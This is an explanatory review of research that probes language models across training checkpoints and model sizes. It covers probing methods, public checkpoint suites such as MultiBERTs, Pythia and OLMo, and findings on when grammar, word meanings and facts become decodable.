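# Probing language models across training checkpoints and model sizes

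## Probes, checkpoints and the measures used

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Probing is a method for finding out what information the network holds internally. A researcher feeds labelled text to the network, records the numbers it computes, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those numbers. The labels might mark each word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. A property is *decodable* when the probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on examples it was not trained on.

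Alain and Bengio established layer-by-layer linear probing in 2017, and for some years researchers applied it mostly to finished models. But a large model takes weeks or months to train, and its developers save copies along the way. Researchers can run the same probe on each copy to see when a property appears, and on models of several sizes to see what changes with scale. In 2019, Saphra and Lopez tracked parts of speech and topics through the training of a recurrent network. Chiang, Huang and Lee probed ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, across its training in a 2020 study. Liu, Wang and colleagues did so for RoBERTa in *Probing Across Time* (2021), using a much wider set of tests.

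### From text to activation vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn, with each layer mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token after one layer is called an activation vector, and probes take these vectors as input. The BERT models trained for *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 120 activation vectors. In the largest model released with *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the same sentence yields 360 vectors of 5,120 numbers.

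BERT and RoBERTa are masked encoders, trained to restore hidden tokens (about 15% of tokens in BERT's case) from the words on both sides. BERT also learns to judge whether one passage follows another. Pythia and OLMo are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it, so a token's vector depends only on that token and its predecessors. In "the bank of the river", a probe on an encoder's vector for "bank" can therefore pick up information about the river, while a probe on a decoder's vector cannot. An encoder's last layer is used to predict the token at its own position, while a decoder's is used to predict the next token, as *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) points out.

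### Steps and checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the program measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of text and adjusts all the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a known step.

Step numbers can't be compared directly across models because batch sizes differ. A Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, while a MultiBERTs step covers 256 sequences of at most 512 tokens, which is at most a sixteenth as many. Pythia has therefore processed as much text by step 1,000 as MultiBERTs has by step 16,000 or later, so tokens are the better unit for comparing the two.

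### Linear probes

Most probes in this field are linear. For a yes-or-no property the probe computes

p(yes | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix with one row per class and a softmax function turns the row scores into probabilities. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of −log p(correct label) as small as possible. The language model itself stays frozen throughout.

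*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a typical method. At each layer, it averages the activation vectors over all tokens in a sentence, trains a single linear layer on these averages for 50 passes over the training examples, and measures accuracy on held-out examples. OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers, so following one property through 37 checkpoints takes 592 probes. Liu and colleagues instead let the probe learn a weighted mixture of all layers, which gives one score per checkpoint but no separate score for each layer.

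Wang and colleagues put all forms of a word, such as "eat" and "ate", on the same side of the split between training and held-out examples. Otherwise, a probe could score well by memorizing individual words.

Liu and colleagues kept the probes linear because, in a pilot study, classifiers with an extra hidden layer scored far higher than linear probes even on a RoBERTa with random weights. In some cases these scores were almost as high as the classifiers reached at any point in RoBERTa's training. A probe that strong learns most of the task itself, so its accuracy changes little as the model trains.

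### Accuracy, AUROC and codelength

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. When there are many classes of unequal size, researchers often report macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over classes.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 3.0 and 2.0 and two false ones 1.0 and 0.5, its AUROC is 1, but its accuracy is only 0.5 if it calls everything above zero true. This can easily happen with a frozen probe, which is trained at one checkpoint and applied to others, because further training of the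 model can shift all the scores together. A refitted probe is trained again at each checkpoint, so it gets a new cut-off each time. Probe error is one minus AUROC. It is useful when AUROC is close to 1, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error.

Neither score reflects how hard the probe had to work. Codelength does. The idea, which Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, take from Voita and Titov, is to imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, in as few bits as possible. The probe helps, because a label to which it gives probability 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits to send, against 1 bit at probability 0.5 and 3.3 bits at 0.1. But the receiver needs the probe too, and sending it costs bits. The total is

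L = −E[Σ log₂ p(label | h)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the code length of the data, summed over all examples. In the second, γ is the prior, a distribution over probe weights fixed before training, and β is the posterior, the distribution that training produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far β is from γ, and E averages over weights drawn from β. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use a prior that favours weights near zero, so every large, precise weight a probe needs increases the divergence.

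As an invented example, sending 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. With a probe on a trained model, the labels might take 300 bits and the probe itself 100, for a total of 400. A probe on an untrained model might fit the labels equally well, but only with an elaborate set of weights that takes 500 bits to send, for a total of 800. The two probes could have the same accuracy, but the codelength for the trained model is half as long. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report this ratio, the codelength at a checkpoint as a percentage of the codelength for the untrained model.

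### The step-0 baseline

A probe can score above chance even on an untrained network. Each token enters as an arbitrary but fixed vector, and the random layers transform it consistently, so the probe can memorise that the vector for "the" goes with the label "determiner". Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured F1 scores above 60% at step 0 on part-of-speech tagging and on coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Reblitz-Richardson got an accuracy of 0.586 at step 0 on pairs of morally loaded and neutral sentences, where chance is 0.5.

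The step-0 baseline is the score of the same probe on the randomly initialised model. Pretraining contributed nothing to this score, so only what a later checkpoint adds to it can count as an effect of training. Liu and colleagues also compared against random guessing, a linear classifier on one random vector per word, and a linear classifier on GloVe vectors, an older kind of word representation that ignores context. The lexical floor is a similar baseline, the score a classifier reaches from the words alone, without activations.

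### Classifier probes and behavioural tests

The word "probe" also covers tests that use only the model's own predictions, with no additional training. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama was born in" followed by a hidden word. A model that ranks "Honolulu" first is taken to know the fact. A similar test for grammar compares two sentences, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the same sentence with "disgusts", and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher score.

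These behavioural tests and classifier probes can disagree. A behavioural test has no trained parameters, so it cannot memorise labels, but the model may hold a fact and still fail to produce it in the required wording. A classifier can pick up information that never affects the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues ran five test packages on RoBERTa, and only one, which covers linguistic properties, trains classifiers. All their factual, commonsense and reasoning scores are behavioural, so a gap in timing between grammar and facts could come partly from the difference in method. Their second linguistic package is also behavioural, which allows a direct comparison with the factual scores.

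### Onset

The onset of a property is the first checkpoint at which a probe's score passes a stated threshold. Reblitz-Richardson uses a fixed threshold, an accuracy of 0.70 averaged over all layers. Liu and colleagues use a relative one, counting the updates the model needs to reach 90, 95 or 97% of its best score at any checkpoint. A relative threshold can also be a share of the gain over the step-0 baseline. The two relative thresholds are easy to confuse, and Liu and colleagues define theirs as a share of the maximum but then describe it as a share of the "improvement".

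Take two invented properties with these accuracies:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Property B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A's onset ranges from step 1,000 to step 10,000, depending on how onset is defined. With a fixed accuracy threshold of 0.70, the onset is at step 1,000. If the threshold is 95% of A's maximum accuracy of 0.93, or 0.884, the onset is at step 5,000. If it is the accuracy at which A has made 95% of its 0.33 gain over step 0, or 0.914, the onset is at step 10,000.

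For B, the three definitions give steps 2,000, 2,000 and 5,000. A comes first under the fixed threshold because it starts higher and has a higher ceiling. B comes first under both relative thresholds because it gets close to its own, lower ceiling sooner. Both orderings are valid, but a claim that one property comes before another means little without the definition used.

The length of the run also affects the maximum and the onset. If training had stopped at step 2,000, A's maximum would be 0.84 and its onset at 95% of the maximum would be step 2,000 instead of 5,000. No onset can be earlier than the first available checkpoint.

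### Public collections of checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints mainly to recover from faults during training, and for a long time few published them. Most research on probing over training now draws on a few open collections.

| Collection | Type | Sizes | Checkpoints | Earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | masked encoder | BERT-base only | 28 for each of 5 runs, plus step 0 | step 0, then step 20,000 |
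| Pythia | decoder | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B parameters | 154 per model | step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on |
| BLOOM | multilingual decoder | 560M to 176B | 4 to 8 usable in three small sizes; every 5,000 steps at 176B | step 1,000 in the small sizes |
| Amber | decoder | 6.7B | 360 | after about 3.5 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | decoder | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 37 in the 1B early-training set, and many later ones | step 0 (1B) |
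| OLMo 3 7B | decoder | 7B | dozens, over three stages | step 0 |

Google's MultiBERTs has 25 runs that differ only in the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. Google has published the untrained starting points (*MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint*), but the next checkpoint comes 20,000 steps later. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that many probe scores had already settled by then, so they trained 29 extra checkpoints to cover those first steps.

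Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was the first suite of models designed for this kind of work. All its models were trained on the same data in the same order. Checkpoints were saved at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The model names are based on total parameter counts, but Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the embedding tables. By that measure, the "70M" model has fewer than 19 million parameters.

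The BigScience collaboration developed BLOOM, whose checkpoints need checking before use. Wang and colleagues found pairs of supposedly different checkpoints that were identical. After removing them, they had six checkpoints left for the 560M model, eight for the 1.1B model and four for the 1.7B model. The 1.7B model's training batches were twice as large as those of the smaller two, so its 300,000 steps cover as much text as 600,000 of theirs. For the full-size model, BigScience published a checkpoint every 5,000 steps.

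Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, split Amber's 1.26 trillion training tokens into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint after each. There is no step-0 checkpoint, so a baseline requires a fresh random initialisation. Four chunks made the training loss diverge, so the team skipped them and reused the first four. They also saved the early checkpoints at lower numerical precision than the later ones, a difference unrelated to learning.

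The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops the OLMo models. The 1B early-training set has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 0, but these come from a rerun of the official model's training. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the rerun starts from the same weights and then drifts slightly from the official model because training on this hardware is not deterministic. The official 1B run continues to step 1,907,359, or four trillion tokens (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). OLMo 3 trains in three stages, and the step count restarts in each. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists a step 1,000 checkpoint for all three stages, and the one in stage 2 comes after more than 1.4 million earlier steps.

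## The order in which encoder models acquire linguistic and factual information

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups probed language models throughout pretraining to see whether some kinds of information become decodable before others. Saphra and Lopez found that parts of speech became decodable before topics in their recurrent network. Later researchers probed BERT and related models, and added tests of facts, common sense and reasoning. Most of them found that grammar becomes decodable early and facts late. They disagreed about whether syntax comes before meaning, and about how much a model still gains late in training.

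### ALBERT: syntax and semantics together

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained an ALBERT for a million steps on 16 GB of text from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg. ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, so the model has only 12 million parameters, which made it practical to store 1,000 checkpoints.

Chiang and colleagues first tested ALBERT on its own training task, restoring hidden words, and also checked whether its output vectors still identified the words it could see. In both tests, ALBERT got function words such as determiners and prepositions right first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns, roughly in that order. Word frequency explains part of this order. ALBERT learned the 50th to 99th most common tokens faster than rarer ones, but there was no clear difference between tokens ranked around 300 and those around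 1,550. Chiang and colleagues therefore think that frequency and part of speech both matter.

Chiang and colleagues next trained linear probes on single layers for four tasks. Two were syntactic tasks, tagging parts of speech and labelling constituents (whether a span is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and so on). They counted the other two as semantic. These were coreference and semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. All four scores rose together. The two syntactic scores climbed quickly for 100,000 steps and then stayed flat for the remaining 900,000, while the score for semantic roles peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly. BERT and ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to spot replaced words, gave similar curves. They concluded that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop at the same time.

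Chiang and colleagues tested ALBERT's factual knowledge every 50,000 pretraining steps, using fill-in-the-blank sentences from T-REx, a collection of facts matched to text. Scores stayed level for some relations and varied widely for others. ALBERT correctly completed "Hamburg airport is named after" at step 200,000, but not at 100,000, 500,000 or one million. Chiang and colleagues inferred that the facts a model can produce depend on the text it has processed recently. They concluded overall that neither linguistic nor world knowledge generally improves as pretraining goes on. Benchmark results were consistent with this. An ALBERT fine-tuned from step 250,000 scored 80.23 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and a further 750,000 steps of pretraining raised that to 81.50 at most.

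### RoBERTa: grammar before facts

Liu and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests on a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa that they retrained on 205 GB of text. They trained it for a million steps, with batches an eighth of the original size to see its progress in finer detail. They saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones during the first 12,800.

| Test package | What it tests | Method | Share of training needed to reach 97% of the best score |
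|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | parts of speech, phrases, named entities, links between words | linear probes | 20% |
| BLiMP | preferring the grammatical sentence of a pair | behavioural | 36% |
| LAMA | facts, and some common sense | behavioural | over half for most tests |
| CAT | preferring the sentence that makes sense | behavioural | over half for most tests |
| oLMpics | comparing objects, combining categories, multi-step questions | behavioural | mostly not learned |

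BLiMP and LAMA are both behavioural tests, so a difference in method can't explain why facts came later than grammar. Some BLiMP tests, including subject-verb agreement, reached their threshold no later than the LKT probes.

The 97% threshold favors the classifier probes, though, because it is a share of the best score and the probes start from a high step-0 baseline. A probe that starts at 0.60 and peaks at 0.95 reaches the threshold after 92% of its gain, while a factual test that starts near zero needs almost 97%. The threshold therefore explains some of the gap between the LKT probes and the factual tests, but probably not most of it, given how slowly the factual scores rose.

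Results on factual and commonsense tests varied. Accuracy rose slowly and steadily on questions from SQuAD (a reading-comprehension set based on Wikipedia) and ConceptNet (everyday knowledge, such as using shampoo to bathe a dog). It hardly improved on Google-RE, which covers facts such as dates and places of birth, and fluctuated on the Winograd test, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The reasoning tests mostly showed no lasting gain. RoBERTa did no better than random guessing at comparing the sizes of objects, and its best score on choosing between words like "always" and "never" came before any training. On another reasoning test, its score rose, fell and rose again. It improved most clearly at naming the category that two things share, such as a ferry and a floatplane.

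Liu and colleagues disagreed with Chiang and colleagues about how models acquire factual knowledge, and attributed the disagreement to the choice of tests. Chiang and colleagues had used only a subset of T-REx, and RoBERTa's performance on T-REx also levelled off quickly, while its performance on SQuAD and ConceptNet kept improving. This is a good explanation, since the results differed between tests within a single model, but it leaves open whether ALBERT would also have kept improving on SQuAD and ConceptNet. ALBERT had a tenth of RoBERTa's parameters and was trained on less than a tenth as much text. Chiang and colleagues repeated their linguistic probes on BERT and ELECTRA, but not their factual test. Both groups found that models learn grammar early and then level off.

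### Changing the text

To check whether this order depends on the training text, Liu and colleagues trained three more RoBERTa models, one on Wikipedia, one on news and one on stories, with about 12 GB of text each. All three learned grammar before facts. The choice of text had little effect on the linguistic probes, more on BLiMP and most on the factual tests, where the model trained on stories learned very slowly. The factual questions come from Wikipedia, which gave the Wikipedia model an advantage. The model trained on stories also did worst on the common-sense tests, although researchers often use stories to study common sense.

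Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of text. Going from 4 GB of Wikipedia to 12 GB made little difference to any kind of test, including the factual ones. A 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories led to faster learning and higher final scores throughout. They suggest that variety matters more than quantity, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the mixture was also larger than the Wikipedia corpora and they didn't train on 36 GB of Wikipedia alone.

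Fine-tuning 14 checkpoints from the main run on eight benchmarks, with the same settings for each, gave similar results. Performance on judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) reached 97% of its best after 16% of pretraining, and performance on classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) did so after 32%. Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) took longer. ReCoRD, a reading task that relies more on common sense, took longer than SQuAD, and the Winograd Schema Challenge took longer than any of the probe packages. MNLI results fell towards the end of pretraining, so the last checkpoint isn't always the best one to fine-tune.

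### Does syntax come before meaning?

Chiang and colleagues had found that syntax and semantics develop together in ALBERT. Liu and colleagues' results don't settle whether they do, because none of their packages separates the two. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, found that the two did not develop together. They mainly studied whether a language model needs linguistic structure to predict words well, and in most of their experiments they removed weights from finished models. As a further check, they probed checkpoints of a RoBERTa model while it trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia.

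The run's best checkpoint came at around epoch 450, where an epoch is one full pass through the corpus. Probes for part-of-speech tagging, constituent labelling and parse-tree reconstruction came close to that checkpoint's scores within 30 to 60 epochs. Scores for named entities and semantic roles kept improving after that.

Both studies tested semantic role labelling, but probe performance peaked early in ALBERT and kept rising in this RoBERTa. The models, corpora and probes all differed, so it's hard to say which difference was responsible. Chiang and colleagues' main results come from a single layer, where probe performance can fall even if the network as a whole still represents the property. The tasks labelled "semantic" also test different abilities. Labelling named entities depends partly on whether the names appeared in the training data, which has little to do with how sentences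 express meaning.

### BERT in finer detail

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues looked more closely at the first steps of training and at the differences within each task. They added early checkpoints to the five MultiBERTs runs at step 10, then every 100 steps up to 1,000, then every 1,000 up to 20,000. The original training text isn't public, so they trained these checkpoints on a similar corpus rebuilt from Wikipedia and books. The new checkpoints' scores fit well with those of the published ones. This gave them 290 checkpoints, 58 per run, and they trained a probe on each checkpoint for each of nine tasks, 2,610 in all.

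Little happened to the probe scores before step 1,000, although the model's errors on its own training task were already falling after about 100 steps. Most scores then rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. What came after that depended on the task:

| Task | F1 after the steep phase |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic of a text | above 90% of the final score by about step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags (categories of word meaning) | similar, but noisier |
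| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | slow climb until about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | small second rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | slight improvement after step 100,000, mostly near the 50% baseline |

By step 10,000, only 0.5% of the way through the two-million-step run, the model has processed 133 million tokens. These results are roughly consistent with an earlier analysis of MultiBERTs, *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (2022), which found that scores were close to the finished model's from step 100,000 onward. The 2022 analysis also found no improvement over a random baseline on some tests of how sentences fit together in a text.

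The later gains differed by class. Among parts of speech, nouns kept improving after the other classes had levelled off. Among named entities, the model levelled off early on times and numbers but kept improving on people, organisations, products and events. These classes, unlike determiners, are open to new members, and a model can't learn to recognise a company, for example, until it has read about it. In dependency parsing, relations between clauses levelled off later than other relations, near step 100,000, and modifier relations improved more strongly from about that point. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model was then learning to combine syntactic information over longer stretches of text, which would also help with sentiment and inference.

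Codelength kept falling for parts of speech after F1 had levelled off. For coreference, inference and question answering, F1 rose little, but codelength shrank relative to the untrained model, so the information was becoming easier to read. The probes also kept changing. During the steep phase, the subspace angle (the angle between the directions that two probes read, where 0 degrees means the same and 90 means unrelated) was about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. By the end it was still 5 to 20 degrees, so the representation can keep changing after accuracy levels off.

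#### Where in the network the information sits

Each probe learned a weight α for every layer, and the weights add up to one. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarised them by their centre of gravity, the sum of each layer's number times its weight:

centre of gravity = Σ αᵢ · i

If a probe puts half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 8, the centre of gravity is 6. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had earlier used this measure on a fully trained BERT. They found that its layers were ordered like a traditional language-processing pipeline, with simple grammatical tasks in lower layers and more complex ones in higher layers.

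In MultiBERTs, that arrangement did not settle until around step 500,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centres of gravity for all nine tasks dropped into the lower half of the network, then climbed together during the steep phase. They separated over the next several hundred thousand steps, as topic moved down, syntax stayed near the middle, and sentiment and inference moved up. The depths were similar across seeds, although probes from different seeds used nearly unrelated directions.

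Nikoulina and colleagues proposed that a model acquires information during training in the same order as that information appears across the layers of a finished BERT. The MultiBERTs results seem to weaken that parallel. Probes could already predict parts of speech and topics well at step 10,000, when the tasks still largely relied on the same layers. A probe on an early checkpoint may therefore find a property at quite a different depth from a probe on the finished model.

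### Counting words instead of steps

Another way to study order is to train separate models on different amounts of text. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, did this with the MiniBERTas, 12 RoBERTas trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. For each size, the developers had trained 10 or 25 models with different settings and released the three that predicted held-out text best. Zhang and colleagues added the standard RoBERTa-base, with about 30 billion words, and three untrained models. They then fitted a curve to the scores for each test:

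E(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · exp(−α · n^β)

Here n is the number of words, P₀ is the score without pretraining and P∞ is the score at which the curve levels off. The constants α and β set how fast the score approaches P∞. A model has made 90% of the possible gain when the exponential term falls to 0.1, which happens at n = (ln 10 / α)^(1/β). Because this threshold is based on gain over the untrained model, a high P₀ doesn't make a model reach it sooner.

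The models made 90% of their gain on syntactic tasks with about 10 million words of training text, but their scores on semantic tasks were still rising slightly after 100 million. On BLiMP, nearly all the gain on agreement came between 1 and 10 million words. The models needed up to 100 million words to learn questions and relative clauses that link distant words, and even RoBERTa-base never properly learned the tests on quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least". At 100 million words, the models' overall BLiMP accuracy was within 9 points of human accuracy.

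Factual scores on LAMA mostly grew fastest after 100 million words. A classifier probe on the Winograd task improved noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, though the dataset is small and the results are noisy. Scores on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, generally rose fastest after 1 billion words and showed little sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Something beyond the linguistic properties in these probes must drive those gains, but Zhang and colleagues leave open what it is. The 30-billion-word model, RoBERTa-base, was also trained on news and web pages as well as the Wikipedia articles and books that the MiniBERTas used, so its gains could come partly from more varied text.

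Zhang and colleagues' codelength results differ from those for MultiBERTs. Their codelength and classifier scores followed nearly the same curve as the number of pretraining words grew. They point out in their 2020 draft that most of the change in codelength came from encoding the labels and little from encoding the probe, so the measure couldn't separate how much information is present from how easy it is to read. They also used probes with a hidden layer, whereas Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used linear ones.

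The figure of 10 million words for syntax also depends on the probe. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) tested the same MiniBERTas with a structural probe, which looks for a transformation of the activations that makes the distance between two words match their distance in the parse tree. Averaged over the three models of each size, the probe recovered 56% of the links in the correct tree at 1 million words, 61% at 10 million, 69% at 100 million and 74% at 1 billion. The largest gain came after Zhang and colleagues' syntactic curve had nearly levelled off. Recovering a whole tree is harder than naming the type of a given phrase, so how early a model learns "syntax" depends on how much of it the test requires.

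Models that scored better on this probe didn't always make better grammatical predictions. On a separate set of behavioural tests, one model trained on 100 million words beat all three trained on 1 billion.

#### Amount of text and length of training

The number of words a model has processed equals the amount of distinct text it has seen only during the first pass through the corpus. In Liu and colleagues' main run, the first pass lasted 360,851 steps, a little over a third of training. The linguistic probes reached their threshold before it ended, so every step up to the threshold used new text. Each MiniBERTa run, however, continued until the model's predictions on held-out text stopped improving, and a model with a small corpus could go over it many times. A figure of 10 million words for syntax therefore describes how much distinct text is enough, not how much training.

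Repetition alone can make information easier for probes to extract. Nikoulina and colleagues' RoBERTa was trained on the same 100 million words in every epoch, yet its scores on entities and semantic roles kept improving. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their models trained on 4 GB and 12 GB of Wikipedia text ended with similar scores. If both ran for a million steps like the main model, the first went through its corpus about 140 times and the second nearly 50 times.

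Raffel and colleagues, who developed the encoder-decoder model T5, processed 34 billion tokens in each training run but varied the corpus. About 500 million distinct tokens gave benchmark results similar to those from 34 billion. In their 2020 draft, Zhang and colleagues took this to suggest that the number of distinct tokens might matter less than the number of training steps, within limits. The published version omits that suggestion and lists other differences between the studies, including T5's larger size and the wording of its tasks.

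Repeating the same text should help most with grammar, since almost any page contains many examples of agreement and word order. Repetition can't teach a model a fact that the corpus doesn't contain, which may be why raising LAMA scores required more distinct text.

### Order and dependence

Encoder models learn about parts of speech first, then parse trees, then meaning, then facts, so it looks as though each skill builds on the one before. This would fit the general view among linguists that working out a sentence's meaning depends on its syntax, which is why Zhang and colleagues found it unsurprising that semantic scores rose later.

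But the same order could arise without any dependence, because training gives a model more examples of common patterns than of rare ones. The named-entity results show how large this effect can be. The model took much longer to level off on companies than on numbers, even though both were part of the same task and tested with the same probe. Recognising companies does not plausibly build on recognising numbers, so dependence is unlikely to explain the gap.

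*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracks how Pythia-12B and two newer models, the encoder Ettin-400M and the decoder Ettin-1B, learn "paired-focus" constructions such as "let alone" during training. The models learned the form of these constructions before their meaning. This comparison is cleaner because form and meaning come from the same sentences, so a difference in frequency can't explain the order. But the meaning also depends on knowing which things are more likely than others, and scores on meaning rose gradually, much like scores on a separate test of world knowledge. The delay could come from the time it takes to learn that knowledge rather than from a need to learn the form first.

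Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured angles between probes for different tasks. Probes for parts of speech and syntactic dependencies used similar directions, and related tasks overlapped more between steps 10,000 and 100,000 than at the end of training. This overlap is equally consistent with one task building on another and with both drawing on some third feature. They note that their study is correlational and recommend training models with targeted interventions to learn more about a particular task. To test whether one skill depends on another, researchers would hold back the earlier skill during training and see whether the later one still appears on time. Zhang and colleagues' draft also lists as an open question whether features learned early help a model learn others.

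Probes can detect grammatical information early in training, but a model may not begin to rely on it until much later. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 fully trained models and found that syntax-probe scores did not explain their performance on BLiMP. Warstadt and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, found that RoBERTa could reliably extract many linguistic features after little pretraining. It needed billions of words before it relied more on those features than on surface cues, such as the presence of a particular word, when generalising to new examples.

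## How facts and meanings become decodable in open decoder models

The encoder studies mostly trained classifiers on BERT and RoBERTa. With the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, researchers can ask the same questions about decoders, the type of model behind today's chatbots. To find out when a decoder learns a fact, they usually check whether it gives the right answer, or how simply its activations map onto that answer, rather than train a classifier. Their results seem to depend mainly on how often a fact appears in the training text, and partly on timing and how they ask the question.

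### Word forms before word meanings

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues tracked how Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo models learned grammar and meaning during training. For grammar, they wrote 32 short prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect ending, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two endings. After "I love", for example, "books." should be more likely than "book.". The full stop rules out continuations such as "book clubs".

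In the Pythia models, the correct forms began to become more likely by about 100 million tokens, or roughly step 50, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. GPT-2 followed a similar course. OLMo 3 levelled off later, between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and its checkpoints don't show when the rise began because the first one after step 0 is at step 1,000. At the end of training, Pythia and OLMo 3 gave the correct form 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one. Common phrases could still lead to errors. For example, every model gave "my" a higher probability than "mine" after "This book is", probably because "is my" is so frequent.

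To track when models learn word meanings, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared each target word's vector at a checkpoint with its vector at the final checkpoint, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions). In Pythia, the similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens of training and levelled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, it levelled off at about 2 trillion tokens. They concluded that models master word forms before word meanings.

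The order is plausible, but this comparison is weak support for it. Similarity to the final checkpoint shows how much a vector has yet to change, but little about the information it already holds. It also always reaches 1 at the last checkpoint, whatever the model has learned. In MultiBERTs, probe directions kept shifting after accuracy had levelled off, so a word's meaning could be fully decodable while its vector was still changing. Probing for word senses at each checkpoint would be a better test.

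The evidence that grammatical information appears early in training is firmer. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a logistic probe on Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural by step 512, after about 1 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy at choosing the verb form was still at chance. An output test can therefore detect information later in training than a probe would, and most of the factual results below come from output tests.

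### How often a fact appears

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when a decoder begins to represent a whole relation, such as a country and its capital, in a simple form. They used a method that Hernandez and colleagues had applied to finished models. Let s be the activation vector for the subject ("France") at a middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The computation between the two is complicated, but a single matrix W and a single vector b may approximate it for every subject in the relation:

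o ≈ β · W s + b

W is the average of the derivative ∂o/∂s over eight example facts, b is the average of o − (∂o/∂s) s, and β is a scaling factor chosen for each relation because the raw W tends to be too small. This method isn't strictly a probe, since it doesn't train on labels, but it similarly tests whether a linear function can map the subject's vector to the object.

Merullo and colleagues scored each map by using it to edit the subject's vector so that the model should give a different subject's answer, then counting how often it did. They call this score causality and treat values above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. They fitted maps for 24 relations at eight checkpoints of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and in the fully trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder. For OLMo, they also searched the training batches and counted how often each subject and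 object appeared together in a sequence.

The causality score correlated with this count at r = 0.82, higher than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Above a certain average count per subject-object pair, relations almost always had a good linear map:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

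Whether a relation had a good map depended on its co-occurrence count, not on how far training had progressed. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens usually had a good map by then. If one pair occurs together once per 100 million tokens and another once per billion, the first reaches 1,000 co-occurrences after 100 billion tokens and the second after a trillion. Frequency alone could therefore make the second fact become decodable ten times later in training.

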